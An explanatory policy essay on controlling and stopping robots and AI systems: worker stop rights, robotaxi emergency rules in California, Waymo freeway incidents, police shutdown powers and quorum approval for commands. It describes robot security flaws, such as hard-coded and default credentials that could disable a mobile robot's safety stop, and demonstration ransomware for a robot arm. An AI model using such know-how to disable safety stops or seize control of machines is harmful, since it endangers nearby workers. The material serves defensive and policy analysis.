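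Workers can recommend halting a whole fleet of robots and leave the decision to someone trained to judge the evidence. Suppose a warehouse picker notices that several robots have begun to brake late. She cannot tell whether the cause is a bad update or a wet floor, and halting all 30 robots would stop the warehouse. She should be able to recommend a halt to the trained person, who should be able to order it without asking a manager who is worried about deliveries. The company should also record each recommendation and the reason for rejecting it, or supervisors could quietly ignore them.

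The Californian arrangement is too slow when a single robot is about to hit someone, because there is no time for the discussion that may be possible during a leak. The picker should press that robot's stop button herself.

Refinery operators know the unit they run, but a remote supervisor may be responsible for a warehouse she has never visited. Before she can choose how a fleet shuts down, she should learn where the ramps, fire doors and heavy loads are at each site. The right to refuse dangerous work applies unchanged to work around robots. A picker who thinks a robot is unsafe should be able to stay out of its aisle while someone checks it.

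### Default and hard-coded passwords in industrial robots

Robots arrive with bad passwords even at companies that employ security staff. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that robot makers take too little responsibility for security and leave it to the factories that use the machines. A grant to Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, paid for part of his research, so he has some interest in presenting the problem as serious. But his teardowns covered common products, including two arms from Universal Robots and a mobile robot from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR).

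Public vulnerability records support much of his complaint. A 2018 record describes a Universal Robots controller with credentials hard-coded into its software that could let an attacker reset its passwords. Records from 2020 describe MiR vehicles with well-known default logins for their control page, some printed in old user guides. Another default password protected the MiR safety controller. An intruder who knew it could load a program that kept the robot from stopping when something came too close. The robot would otherwise drive normally, so staff might not notice until it hit someone.

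The hard-coded credentials were the manufacturer's fault, because a customer cannot change a password that is fixed in the software. MiR was also responsible for shipping robots with the same well-known default logins, but a site that had clear instructions for changing them and never did so shares that responsibility. A factory that connects a robot directly to the internet adds another risk. Mayoral-Vilches reports a scan that found exposed systems in 34 countries running DDS, communication software found in many robots. DDS also runs on other machines, so the scan does not show how many of those systems were robots.

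It is harder to establish whether the password flaws are gone. A 2021 US government advisory directed MiR's customers to newer software, while the main advice for the older Universal Robots controller was to restrict access to it. A factory may go years without updating a working robot because an update could interrupt production, and a default password can remain after an update if nobody changes it. The thesis's surveys of robot developers date from 2019 and 2020, and the 2026 survey by Gong and colleagues reviewed research papers rather than factories. None of these surveys can show how many industrial robots still accept a default login.

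An intruder can also take control away from the employer. The thesis describes Akerbeltz, demonstration ransomware for a Universal Robots UR3 arm. It locks the arm's control screen, disables most of its functions and displays a message on top. The attacker then decides when the factory can run its robot again.

Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* gives a sample policy for a company that uses a welding robot alongside people. Each worker logs in at the pendant with a personal password and wears an electronic bracelet. The robot logs the worker out after losing contact with the bracelet for a set time, such as a minute, and nobody can use it while the bracelet is out of range. This prevents a passer-by from using an abandoned session, except in the interval before the logout. The emergency stop and the means of freeing a trapped person must work without the bracelet, because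 otherwise a flat battery could result in someone losing a hand.

The policy also shows the problem with copying office computer rules for robots. Staff who suspect a virus are supposed to leave the device on, give it no commands and disconnect it from the network. Leaving a computer on can preserve evidence, but if a welding arm is still moving, workers should stop it first and deal with the evidence afterwards.

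### The ARC proposal: one robot, one task and one site

A warehouse with good passwords may still let a robot do a job it is unsuited for. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose separating a robot's capabilities from its permissions. Under their scheme, a company would first test the AI model, and an independent body would test the complete robot. The site operator and a named responsible person would then authorize one robot to do one class of task at one site. A robot authorized to carry boxes in a warehouse would need a new authorization to deliver meals in a care home, and its experience there would not justify letting it into a private house.

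A grant starts as provisional and becomes earned after at least 400 supervised hours. In the meal delivery example, the robot's behaviour must not require human intervention more than 0.25 times per 100 hours. The robot must also follow its prescribed fallback at least 98% of the time, and no serious incident may remain unresolved. A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the grant, while an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. If the robot's record no longer meets the conditions, the grant is automatically suspended and the robot automatically loses one level of autonomy.

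Automatic suspension has an advantage because a manager who has paid for a robot may be reluctant to admit it is unsafe. However, the proposal is an unreviewed preprint from Wybe Labs, the company developing both the robot test and the authorization scheme. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds.

A simple calculation shows why the thresholds need testing. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one in 400 hours. If interventions happen independently, a robot that needs *m* of them on average in that time has this chance of passing:

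chance of passing = e⁻ᵐ(1 + m)

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, exactly at the limit | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5, twice the limit | 2 | 41% |
| 1, four times the limit | 4 | 9% |

A robot that needs help twice as often as the rule allows would pass about two times in five. The test is even weaker for rare injuries. A robot that hurts someone once every 1,000 hours on average has a 67% chance of completing 400 hours without hurting anyone. A longer trial would catch more bad robots, but supervising it would cost more, and a care home might wait months for a safe robot.

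Suspending a grant is also different from stopping a robot. In their later paper, ARC-2, Eide and Holt propose, for example, that a robot that loses its authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair should slow down, finish supporting the patient and then hand over to a qualified person. They would also set aside an isolated bad result until someone confirms it or rules out a measurement error, so that one faulty sensor reading doesn't lower a robot's permitted limits. Immediate dangers, such as a collision, would still stop the robot at once.

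Under ARC-2, a suspended robot can also regain full authorization in stages. At first, a person approves each important action before the robot carries it out. The robot then works under full supervision for a trial period. The cause and the repair are audited before full authorization is restored. Eide and Holt reason that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent will hide failures. That is plausible, and a named responsible person who might lose their job over a suspension would have an even stronger reason to hide them. False readings are another risk, since an attacker who can forge them could get every robot in the warehouse suspended without stealing a password.

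*ARC* does not settle who may issue, suspend, revoke or audit the credentials, though it suggests private bodies, industry groups or national regulators. ARC-2 also leaves unclear how duties would be divided between the manufacturer and the company that uses the robot. Naming a person helps investigators establish who approved a task, but that person can prevent an accident only if they have the information and authority to suspend the robot.

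### How many robots one supervisor can watch

Remote supervision saves money only if one person can supervise many robots. Suppose each working robot in the warehouse needs help at random times, once an hour on average, and each request takes the supervisor two minutes on average. Thirty such requests fill an hour, so one supervisor could help 30 robots without delay only if their requests never overlapped. Requests sometimes arrive together, so some robots have to wait.

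For *N* robots, with *T* minutes of work between requests and *m* minutes for each request, the average wait is:

wait = Nm/(1 − P₀) − T − m

Here P₀ is the share of time in which the supervisor has nothing to do. In the standard queueing model, it equals 1 divided by the sum of N!/(N − k)! × (m/T)ᵏ for *k* from 0 to *N*. With these figures, the results are:

| Robots per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
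|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 46 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 87% | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 99% | 19 minutes |

Going from 20 robots to 40 makes the wait more than seven times as long. A supervisor with 20 robots is idle for over a third of the day. That spare time keeps the queue short, though a manager may see it as room to assign more robots. The model leaves out surges in requests like the one Waymo faced during San Francisco's blackout.

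A seven-minute wait for help is acceptable for a robot that has stopped in an empty aisle because it can't read a label, but far too long for one that is holding a patient. Urgent requests should therefore skip the queue, and someone on site must be able to help. The employer should base the number of robots per supervisor on the longest acceptable wait for each task, rather than on how many fit on the supervisor's screen, and check that number with realistic drills.

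### Who is in control during a handover

In the warehouse example, the supervisor radios the technician to take over a robot that has stopped on a ramp. The technician walks towards it, believing the supervisor is holding it still. She thinks he has already switched it to manual and turns to the next robot in her queue. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that unclear shared control may leave each side expecting the other to act.

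That survey recommends that a handover tell the recipient what the robot is doing, what hazard has appeared, what the robot can and cannot do, and how much time is left. A log should record when control changed and whether the recipient took it. For the robot on the ramp, the message might be "holding 20 kilograms, left wheel slipping, brakes on". A message that said only "Please take over" would leave the technician to discover the load and the slipping wheel.

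ARC-2 would also set the rules for a takeover in advance. Eide and Holt say the robot's authorization should specify the qualifications of the person taking over, the longest acceptable delay and what happens if nobody suitable responds in time. In that case, the robot would make a controlled stop. Without these terms, a robot that asks for "a human" might get a nearby cleaner who has never used a pendant.

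Pilots avoid confusion over who has control with a spoken exchange in which one offers control, the other accepts and the first confirms. A robot's control system can require the same of its controllers. The supervisor offers control, the technician accepts at the pendant, and a light on the robot shows who has control. The supervisor remains responsible for the robot until the technician accepts. If the supervisor's connection fails before then, the robot stays in its safe state until someone takes control.

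When a shift changes during a repair, the incoming technician should put his padlock on the battery switch before the outgoing technician removes hers, so that the robot is never unlocked in between. The overlap is safe because a padlock only prevents movement. The outgoing holder of override must instead give it up before the incoming holder receives it, because if both held it at once, one might drive the robot forward while the other reached under it.

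## Shutdown powers of regulators, police and emergency services

Officials often have authority over a machine but no practical means of controlling it. For example, the law may entitle a firefighter to have a warehouse robot that is jammed in a fire door moved, but she has no login, no padlock key and no experience with its handheld control. How a state gives officials the means of control determines how fast they can act, what a hacker could exploit and how easily they could misuse the power.

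### Four forms of public power

A state can hold a credential itself, which lets an officer send the stop command from a police computer. It can also order the company that holds the credential to use it. Officials who reach the machine can use a control on it. A state can also bar a product from sale, which keeps new machines out of use but does not stop those already running.

| Form of power | How soon it affects a machine | What an attacker would need | How officials could abuse it |
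|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a credential | Seconds, if the link works | A stolen official credential | In secret, against many machines |
| Ordering the company to act | Minutes to days | To pass as an official | By pressing a company to comply with a bad order |
| Using a control at the scene | Seconds after someone arrives | To stand beside the machine | Against one machine, usually in view of witnesses |
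| Barring a product from sale | Months or years | No remote way in | By favouring some manufacturers over others |

An officer with her own credential doesn't have to wait for the company. That would have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when the city's emergency staff were stuck on hold. But many officers would need the credential for it to be useful on the street. Suppose 5,000 officers each have one, and each has a 0.1% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

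1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A police force could leave the credential with a few specialists at headquarters instead. An officer would then have to call them, which might take as long as calling the manufacturer.

If police order the company to shut down a robot, they do not need a credential of their own. An attacker posing as police would have to fool an employee, who can call the station to check, and the company has its own record of what officials asked for. However, a company may obey an order before anyone has tested whether it is lawful. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models under a government directive, although it disputed the government's reasons. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

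A physical control at the scene is the hardest to attack remotely, and each use affects only one machine, but somebody has to reach the machine to use it. A sales ban is the slowest of the four, but it can prevent a danger that officials could not deal with one robot at a time, such as a shared key in every unit of a model.

### California's rules for robotaxis

California's rules for driverless cars combine orders to the company with controls at the scene. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars, adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and the main duties towards emergency services took effect on July 1. The rules apply only to road vehicles, but they are a model for household robots.

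California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that it has an emergency phone line "staffed to ensure calls are picked up within 30 seconds" whenever its cars are on public roads. The manufacturer must also provide a two-way voice device that lets an officer near the car reach its remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the officer move it, or move it as the officer directs, so the company keeps the credential while the officer decides how to use it.

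Thirty seconds would be far shorter than the 53 minutes that one San Francisco employee spent on hold. But the limit covers only the time taken to answer, and the officer must then explain which car she means and what is wrong with it. In 30 seconds, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers almost 900 metres. The phone line therefore suits a robotaxi that is blocking a fire station, but it is too slow for one that is driving towards road workers. It will also be hardest to staff during a blackout or an earthquake, when many officials call at once.

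Officials can also clear an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies a place that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour can cover 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so some cars may still be entering the area when the company sends the instruction. A company whose cars violate the zone can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

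The statute behind the rules, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, gives a non-exhaustive list of who can send these messages, including emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders. They can use any "commonly available communication methods" and identify the place by a street address or an intersection. This makes the system easy to use in a crisis, but the statute does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. A prankster posing as a dispatcher could clear a neighbourhood of robotaxis. This could strand passengers, but it would do less harm than using a stolen credential to stop the vehicles in the road.

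Officials have to prepare before they can use the power. After an official notifies a company that they want to send geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A fire department that gives notice only when a wildfire reaches the town could therefore wait about six weeks for that information.

The DMV's override provisions do not require manufacturers to install a manual override, although its press release lists access to manual override systems among the requirements. The duty in the regulation applies only if the vehicle "is equipped with an override system". Police and firefighters must then be able to use it to immobilize or move the car in an emergency, and the manufacturer must train them to do so. If a car has no override and its network connection fails, a firefighter cannot use the phone line to move it either.

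The rules also use the manufacturer's ability to disable automated driving in privately owned cars. A manufacturer must keep the automated driving system in such a car from operating on public roads until the car has the latest validated safety and map updates. If the DMV suspends the manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must stop deploying affected cars with the feature switched on and tell their owners why. This deals quickly with a dangerous defect, but someone who cannot drive could lose her transport because of a fault that has never appeared in her own car. A similar rule for assistive robots would need to provide their users with other help.

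### How the rules have worked since July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, three days after the emergency duties took effect. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes despite a geofence planned for the event. Shuttle buses got stuck in the same traffic, and some vehicles reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not get through, so removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

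The fireworks were a poor test of the two-minute rule. The state defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which a scheduled show is not, and the news report does not mention an emergency message. But they showed that an order to leave can fail when the streets are full, because no remote or manual override can drive a car through a crowd or recharge its battery. Keeping the cars away beforehand is more reliable, and the city tried this in October. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* describes a zone on the northern waterfront that robotaxis could not enter between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. for three days, though taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers could.

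The same article reports that during the December 2025 blackout, city officials could not get through to Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie called the company personally. If the 30-second rule works, any dispatcher should be able to get a response without the mayor's help. Response times recorded in real emergencies would show whether the rule works, but the news coverage does not include them.

Lurie soon asked the state to go further and require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data with cities and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events. A San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for cars that obstruct emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). By late July, federal standards with a similar aim were under discussion (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo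 fiascos*, 2026). San Diego's council called for stronger safeguards in September, after robotaxis had impeded first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

In early November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. A driverless Waymo drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. It is unclear whether anyone tried the emergency line, but officers facing a car at freeway speed could hardly have waited for an answer, and they had no other quick way to stop it.

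Three other Waymos had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates that incident to November 5 and the one on Interstate 280 to the next day, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* places both in the following week. On November 11, within six days of both incidents by either account, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

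The DMV could act this quickly because it did not have to wait for an injury. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo said that there was no collision or injury on Route 101. A near miss among road workers can still meet that definition, which is sensible because waiting for a death would mean acting too late.

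The order was also narrow. Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on surface streets, and the company could test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The rules allow the DMV to reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or to require a person in each car, so it can restrict a service without shutting it down. Although the order applied only in California, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

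Deciding when to let the cars return has been harder. Seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on May 18. The company paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and updated their software, and the cars began returning to freeways in July. Within four months, they were driving into construction zones again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this time the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before it considers lifting the order. Because the first fix failed, it would be reasonable for the DMV to insist on tests that Waymo did not design.

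The rules may not survive in their present form. The law firm Covington says some equipment requirements, including the two-way voice device, may encroach on areas that federal law reserves for the national road-safety agency. The 30-second phone line is less vulnerable to that objection, since a company can answer its phone without changing the car. The California Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, has vowed legal action.

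### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

A regulator can restrict robotaxis at once, which is unusual among AI systems. Perez analyzed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop at all in roughly 80% of them.

Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently. Perez had fixed the protocol in advance, so he could not adjust the rules to fit the results. The models' agreement doesn't prove that they read an incident correctly, because both can make the same mistake, especially if they learned from similar text. The estimate also covers every kind of AI harm, from false information to economic loss, so it is not a failure rate for robots.

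The 80% is also probably higher than the share of all dangerous situations in which nobody intervenes, because a collection of harmful incidents may leave out cases where someone halted a robot before it hurt anyone. A factory might have a thousand successful emergency stops and one injury, and only the injury would be counted. Perez's figure shows how rarely a stop accompanied a known harm, but it doesn't measure how well stop controls work when people use them.

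His more useful finding for deciding who should hold which power is that, in cases where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop physical harms and the legal or institutional authority to stop other harms. Giving police the right to halt a robot therefore achieves little if the robot has no suitable control. Lawmakers can require such a control in advance, as Congress did in 1893 when it made interstate railways fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

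Few lawmakers have done this for AI. Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, seven have binding stop requirements, and even those don't fully specify how different parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. California's vehicle rules are more specific about coordination because they name the officials who can give an order and set time limits for the company.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an AI system at every point where it can be stopped, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. He also wants regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence, and safeguards for when the stop fails. The infrastructure powers need care with robots, because if a regulator ordered a cloud company to disconnect a fleet, robots that stop wherever they lose contact could block roads and doorways, as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan. The regulator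 would need to know what each model does when it loses contact before giving the order.

### The US restriction on new foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the United States used the slowest of the four powers against foreign-made robots. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its list of products that pose an unacceptable national-security risk. An FCC fact sheet defines these devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines (FCC, 2026).

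Most electronic devices need approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and a product on the list cannot get a new approval. A group of executive agencies convened by the White House made the security decision, and the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that the commission was then required to add the robots. FCC staff did not decide for themselves whether the robots were dangerous.

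The agencies warned that hostile actors could spy on Americans through the robots' data or "remotely commandeer the robots". The DJI and Unitree flaws they cite show that strangers could gain control of many machines, but not that a foreign government has done so. The concern about governments is still reasonable, because a state may be able to force a manufacturer on its territory to hand over a key that signs software updates, which better passwords in American homes would not prevent.

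The restriction applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models that already had approval, and owners can keep using their robots. The waiver for their security patches runs until at least January 2029. It leaves the manufacturer with the update power that the agencies fear, but that is probably a smaller risk than leaving known flaws unpatched. A family that buys an approved model in December 2028 might be sure of only about a month of patches.

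The country of manufacture is also a poor measure of a robot's security. SharkNinja, an American company, took 141 days to fix a flaw that exposed its customers' vacuums. A domestic manufacturer can leave the same key in every robot as easily as a foreign one can. Security tests of all new models, including the company's servers and update keys, would address the danger more directly. Testing would be slower and more expensive and could not rule out future pressure from a foreign government, so there is a case for using both.

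Another objection is that the restriction, which Alden supports partly to help American industry, is protectionism presented as security. Fewer foreign models could raise prices, which would matter most to disabled people who might benefit from a cheap household robot. The restriction also does not affect federal purchases. If the robots are too dangerous for homes, it is fair to ask which other rules protect government offices.

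Manufacturers can apply to the Department of War, the US defence department, for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. This allows the government to admit a safe foreign model, but it also lets one department decide which companies can enter the market. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to detect, although the department would have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

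### What the kill-switch proposals actually cover

Several official texts mention kill switches without giving police or regulators a way to stop a robot. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked robot designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The request was a non-binding recommendation in a model code for designers, and it left open who would control the switch.

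The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, and California's September 2026 order both concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In October, Perez wrote that Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Shutting down a model could affect a robot that depends on it, but the robot would still need a way to put down a pan or lower a patient without the model.

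The one-click switch in China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots could stop a companion robot from simulating affection while leaving its arms free to move. It gives users some protection against emotional manipulation but should not be counted as an emergency stop. South Korean law already provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, according to Perez, though these services are different from machines.

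### Police power to stop a private machine

The European police proposal to remotely switch off a fleeing driver's car, apparently dropped by 2017, would have gone much further than any of these, and it raises the same questions for robots.

A high-speed chase endangers pedestrians, passengers and the police, and a controlled remote stop could end it sooner. A police officer might also need to stop a robot remotely if its owner is using it to attack someone behind a locked door, because the owner will not press the stop button and the officer cannot reach it.

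But every car would need the receiver, including those whose drivers never flee. If police stopped 1,000 of a country's 10 million cars each year, then for each car stopped, another 9,999 would carry a receiver that a criminal might learn to use. The police could also use it for purposes its supporters never mentioned, such as keeping people from driving to a protest. Power over household robots would be even more intrusive if it included control of their cameras or arms. Any law should therefore treat stopping a robot, steering it and looking through its cameras as separate powers.

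A warrant would require an officer to show a judge why the police need to stop a particular machine. It should name the machine, the command and the reason, so that police who are allowed to stop a suspect's robot can't also use it to search his bedroom. There is no time to get a warrant during an attack, so the law could let an officer act at once when someone faces serious injury, provided that a judge reviews the decision within a day. If the judge finds that there was no emergency, the owner should be able to claim compensation, and the police should not be able to use anything they recorded.

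Notifying people of a shutdown lets them discover if it was a mistake. If a robot stops without explanation, its owner may think it has broken and restart it, or spend days trying to repair it. The robot should show that police have stopped it and how to contact them. Warning a violent suspect would defeat the purpose of the stop, so notice may have to come afterward, but it should be automatic. Officials can easily neglect to give notice. California's DMV issued its freeway order restricting Waymo on November 11, but the public learned of it only when a newspaper reported it on November 17.

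A time limit keeps an emergency order from becoming permanent if nobody remembers to cancel it. California requires a geofencing message to state an initial duration, but officials can extend it where necessary, and the statute sets no maximum. An order against a private person's robot could expire after an hour unless a judge renewed it. Expiry should lift only the police block and leave in place any safety lock that followed an accident.

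California's freeway order has no end date. This is easier to justify than an open-ended police shutdown, because Waymo can present evidence that it has solved the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once that evidence satisfies it. A person whose robot the police have stopped may have no defect to fix or evidence to present, so the police should have to justify each extension.

An appeal lets the owner or company challenge the facts. In California, the DMV must normally give a manufacturer 30 days' written notice before suspending or restricting a permit. If there is an imminent hazard, it can act at once, and the manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. Acting before the hearing is sensible when people could be killed, but the DMV's director, or an employee the director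 appoints, conducts the hearing. An independent judge would be better placed to find that the department had made a mistake.

Twenty-one days would also be far too long for someone who needs a robot to get out of bed. That person should have a hearing the same day, or a carer until the hearing. The California hearing is for the manufacturer. A similar system for robots would have to let the people who depend on a machine appeal too, since the manufacturer might decide that one customer's case is not worth the legal fees.

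These protections also depend on who holds the credential. If police can send a stop command themselves, the robot will stop whether or not the officer has a warrant, and a court may hear of it only if somebody complains. If the officer has to go through the company, an employee can ask for the warrant number before acting. This takes time, and the employee may give in to a persistent officer, but at least one person outside the police has the chance to refuse an unlawful order.

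## Dividing the powers among several holders

Families, warehouses and manufacturers can also guard against misuse by dividing control, much as a state does when it makes police go through the company. They can use any or all of five methods on a single robot: giving each holder different powers, letting any one holder stop the robot, requiring several holders to agree, lending a power for a limited time, and allowing emergency access that somebody reviews afterwards.

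### Separate powers and shared stops

A designer can separate the powers by listing every command the robot accepts and deciding who needs each one. The robot then checks every signed command against that list. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for least privilege, which means giving each user, service and AI model only the capabilities its role requires. An AI model that plans how to carry a pan doesn't need to add users or install software. Least privilege also limits what a thief can do with a stolen login.

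This protection fails if holding one power lets someone take another. Whoever signs updates can rewrite the list of permissions, so update keys need stricter protection than any other credential. Separation can also leave a robot stuck when the only person allowed to release it is on holiday. Staff who expect this may borrow her password before she leaves, which gives them her power as well as their own. Each power therefore needs at least two holders, and somebody has to decide whether each holder can act alone.

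Letting any holder act alone is the fastest way to stop a robot remotely. The robot obeys the first valid command from any holder, then tells the other holders who it came from, so that nobody restarts the robot without knowing why it stopped. This works even if only one holder is awake and online. But one malicious holder can stop the robot needlessly, and each holder who sees a danger may assume somebody else has already dealt with it.

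### The quorum calculation

Under quorum approval, a command takes effect only when a set number of holders agree. One holder proposes the command and gives a reason. The others check it, and each one who agrees signs it with their own key. The robot acts once it has counted enough valid signatures. Like other signed messages, the approvals need an expiry time.

Suppose a robot has three holders. When a command is necessary, each has a 90% chance of being reachable and agreeing to it. Each also has a 1% chance that an attacker controls their credential. If these events are independent, the chance that at least two of the three approve a needed command is:

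3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

The first term is the chance that exactly two approve, and the second is the chance that all three do. Replacing 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.1 with 0.99 gives the chance that an attacker controls enough credentials to send a wrongful command, which is about 0.03%. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

| Approvals required | A needed command succeeds | A wrongful command is possible |
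|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Requiring a second approval makes a wrongful command about 100 times less likely, but makes a needed command fail 28 times as often. If all three holders must approve, more than a quarter of needed commands fail. Requiring approval from three of five holders makes both wrongful commands and failures of needed ones much less likely than requiring two of three, but few families have five people to ask.

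The right rule for each power depends on how much harm a wrongful command does compared with the failure of a needed one. If needed commands and attempted attacks are equally common, requiring two approvals instead of one reduces expected harm when this ratio is above 0.92 (2.7 ÷ 2.94). Requiring all three instead of two reduces it only when the ratio is above about 800. In practice, needed commands are probably more common than attacks, which raises both thresholds.

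The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to collect signatures. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examines emergency controls in blockchain finance, where software lends and trades digital money without a bank. One system it describes has both a kill switch and a group of guardians, four of whom must sign to pause it. The kill switch is faster but concentrates trust, while the group provides oversight but takes longer to coordinate. A delay of a few minutes can cost a lender money, but a robot swinging its arms at a child must be stopped in less than a minute.

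### When the holders share a login

All these figures assume that one holder's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A shared cloud login breaks that assumption. Suppose the three holders approve commands through the same cloud service, which works 99% of the time and which an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling. An attacker who controls it can forge all three approvals. For the rule that requires two, the chance of a wrongful command becomes:

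0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000298 ≈ 1.03%

That is about 35 times the earlier figure. If the rule requires all three approvals, the chance rises from 0.0001% to 1%, a factor of ten thousand. The third approval now gives almost no protection against attack, but it still makes needed commands fail far more often. If the three holders also share one account and password, the robot has a single credential, even if the screen shows several approvals.

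The robot should therefore count the signatures itself, and holders should sign with keys that never leave their own devices. An intruder on the server could then block or delay an approval but not forge one. At least one holder also needs a way to reach the robot without the cloud, such as a key that works at the machine.

Giving people separate keys doesn't make them independent. Three adults in one house are usually asleep at the same time, and a violent partner can force someone else to approve a command. The robot cannot distinguish that approval from a willing one.

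### Easy to stop, hard to release

These calculations support making a robot easy to stop but hard to override, release or update. One holder should be enough to stop it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one. A wrongful release can repeat an accident, while a failed approval usually means waiting for an approver, which favours requiring two approvals for release. A bad update can harm a whole fleet, so updates justify even more approvals, preferably with spare approvers.

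Eide and Holt apply the same principle to a robot's permissions. The permissions narrow automatically when evidence of a problem is confirmed, but only a human review can widen them. They reason that a mistaken restriction can be undone, while giving a robot too much authority may cause irreversible harm.

The blockchain lending service Compound works in a similar way. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a study of organizations whose members vote through blockchain software, reports that a group of four to six people can pause borrowing, transfers and two other functions. The company that built Compound held this pause power until 2021, when it handed it to the group. The study does not count the pause power as a complete emergency shutdown, because it covers only certain functions. Changes to the program's code take effect only after a delay, so that members can review them.

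The rule fails when stopping is dangerous. If a robot is lifting a patient, a needless stop may be as harmful as a missed one. Requiring two approvals would then be slightly better, based on the figures above. But nobody should have to find a second approver while the robot is crushing the patient's arm. Instead, a person in the room could choose between an immediate halt and a controlled lowering, while a remote stop would always lower the patient first.

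A robotaxi that receives a stop command on a railway crossing should clear the crossing before it stops. Suppose a train travelling at 100 km/h is 500 metres away and will arrive in 18 seconds. A 5-metre car moving at 5 metres per second needs 4 seconds to clear a 15-metre crossing. If a passenger's stop command halts the car on the rails, and two remote employees must agree to release it, they have less than 18 seconds to notice, agree and act. If the car has broken down, no credential can move it, and somebody has to get the passengers out and ask the railway to stop the train.

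The number of approvals a command needs should depend on the harm it could do in the robot's present situation. Strict rules for release and override can trap people if, for example, a stopped robot blocks a stairwell and firefighters can't move it immediately. Requiring several signatures for an urgent security fix can give attackers time to exploit the fault. The manufacturer could let one signer send a fix that only turns off the vulnerable function, such as remote piloting, and require more signatures for an update that adds or changes abilities.

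### Lending a power for a limited time

A daughter who is going away can lend a neighbour the power to pilot her father's robot. Her phone signs a digital certificate that specifies the neighbour, the robot, the permitted commands and the end time. The neighbour's phone sends this certificate with each command, and the robot checks the signatures and uses its own clock to confirm that the certificate hasn't expired. The certificate should also bar the neighbour from lending the power to anyone else unless the daughter allows it.

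The neighbour's access ends on Sunday night even if the daughter forgets about it and the robot is offline. This is the main advantage over a shared password.

A temporary power can also expire just before somebody needs it. Several blockchain services give emergency teams time-limited powers to pause trading. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* reports that when an attacker struck Balancer, a trading service, the team paused the pools of money it still had the power to pause and contained the loss there. If that power had expired, the team would have needed another way to stop the attack.

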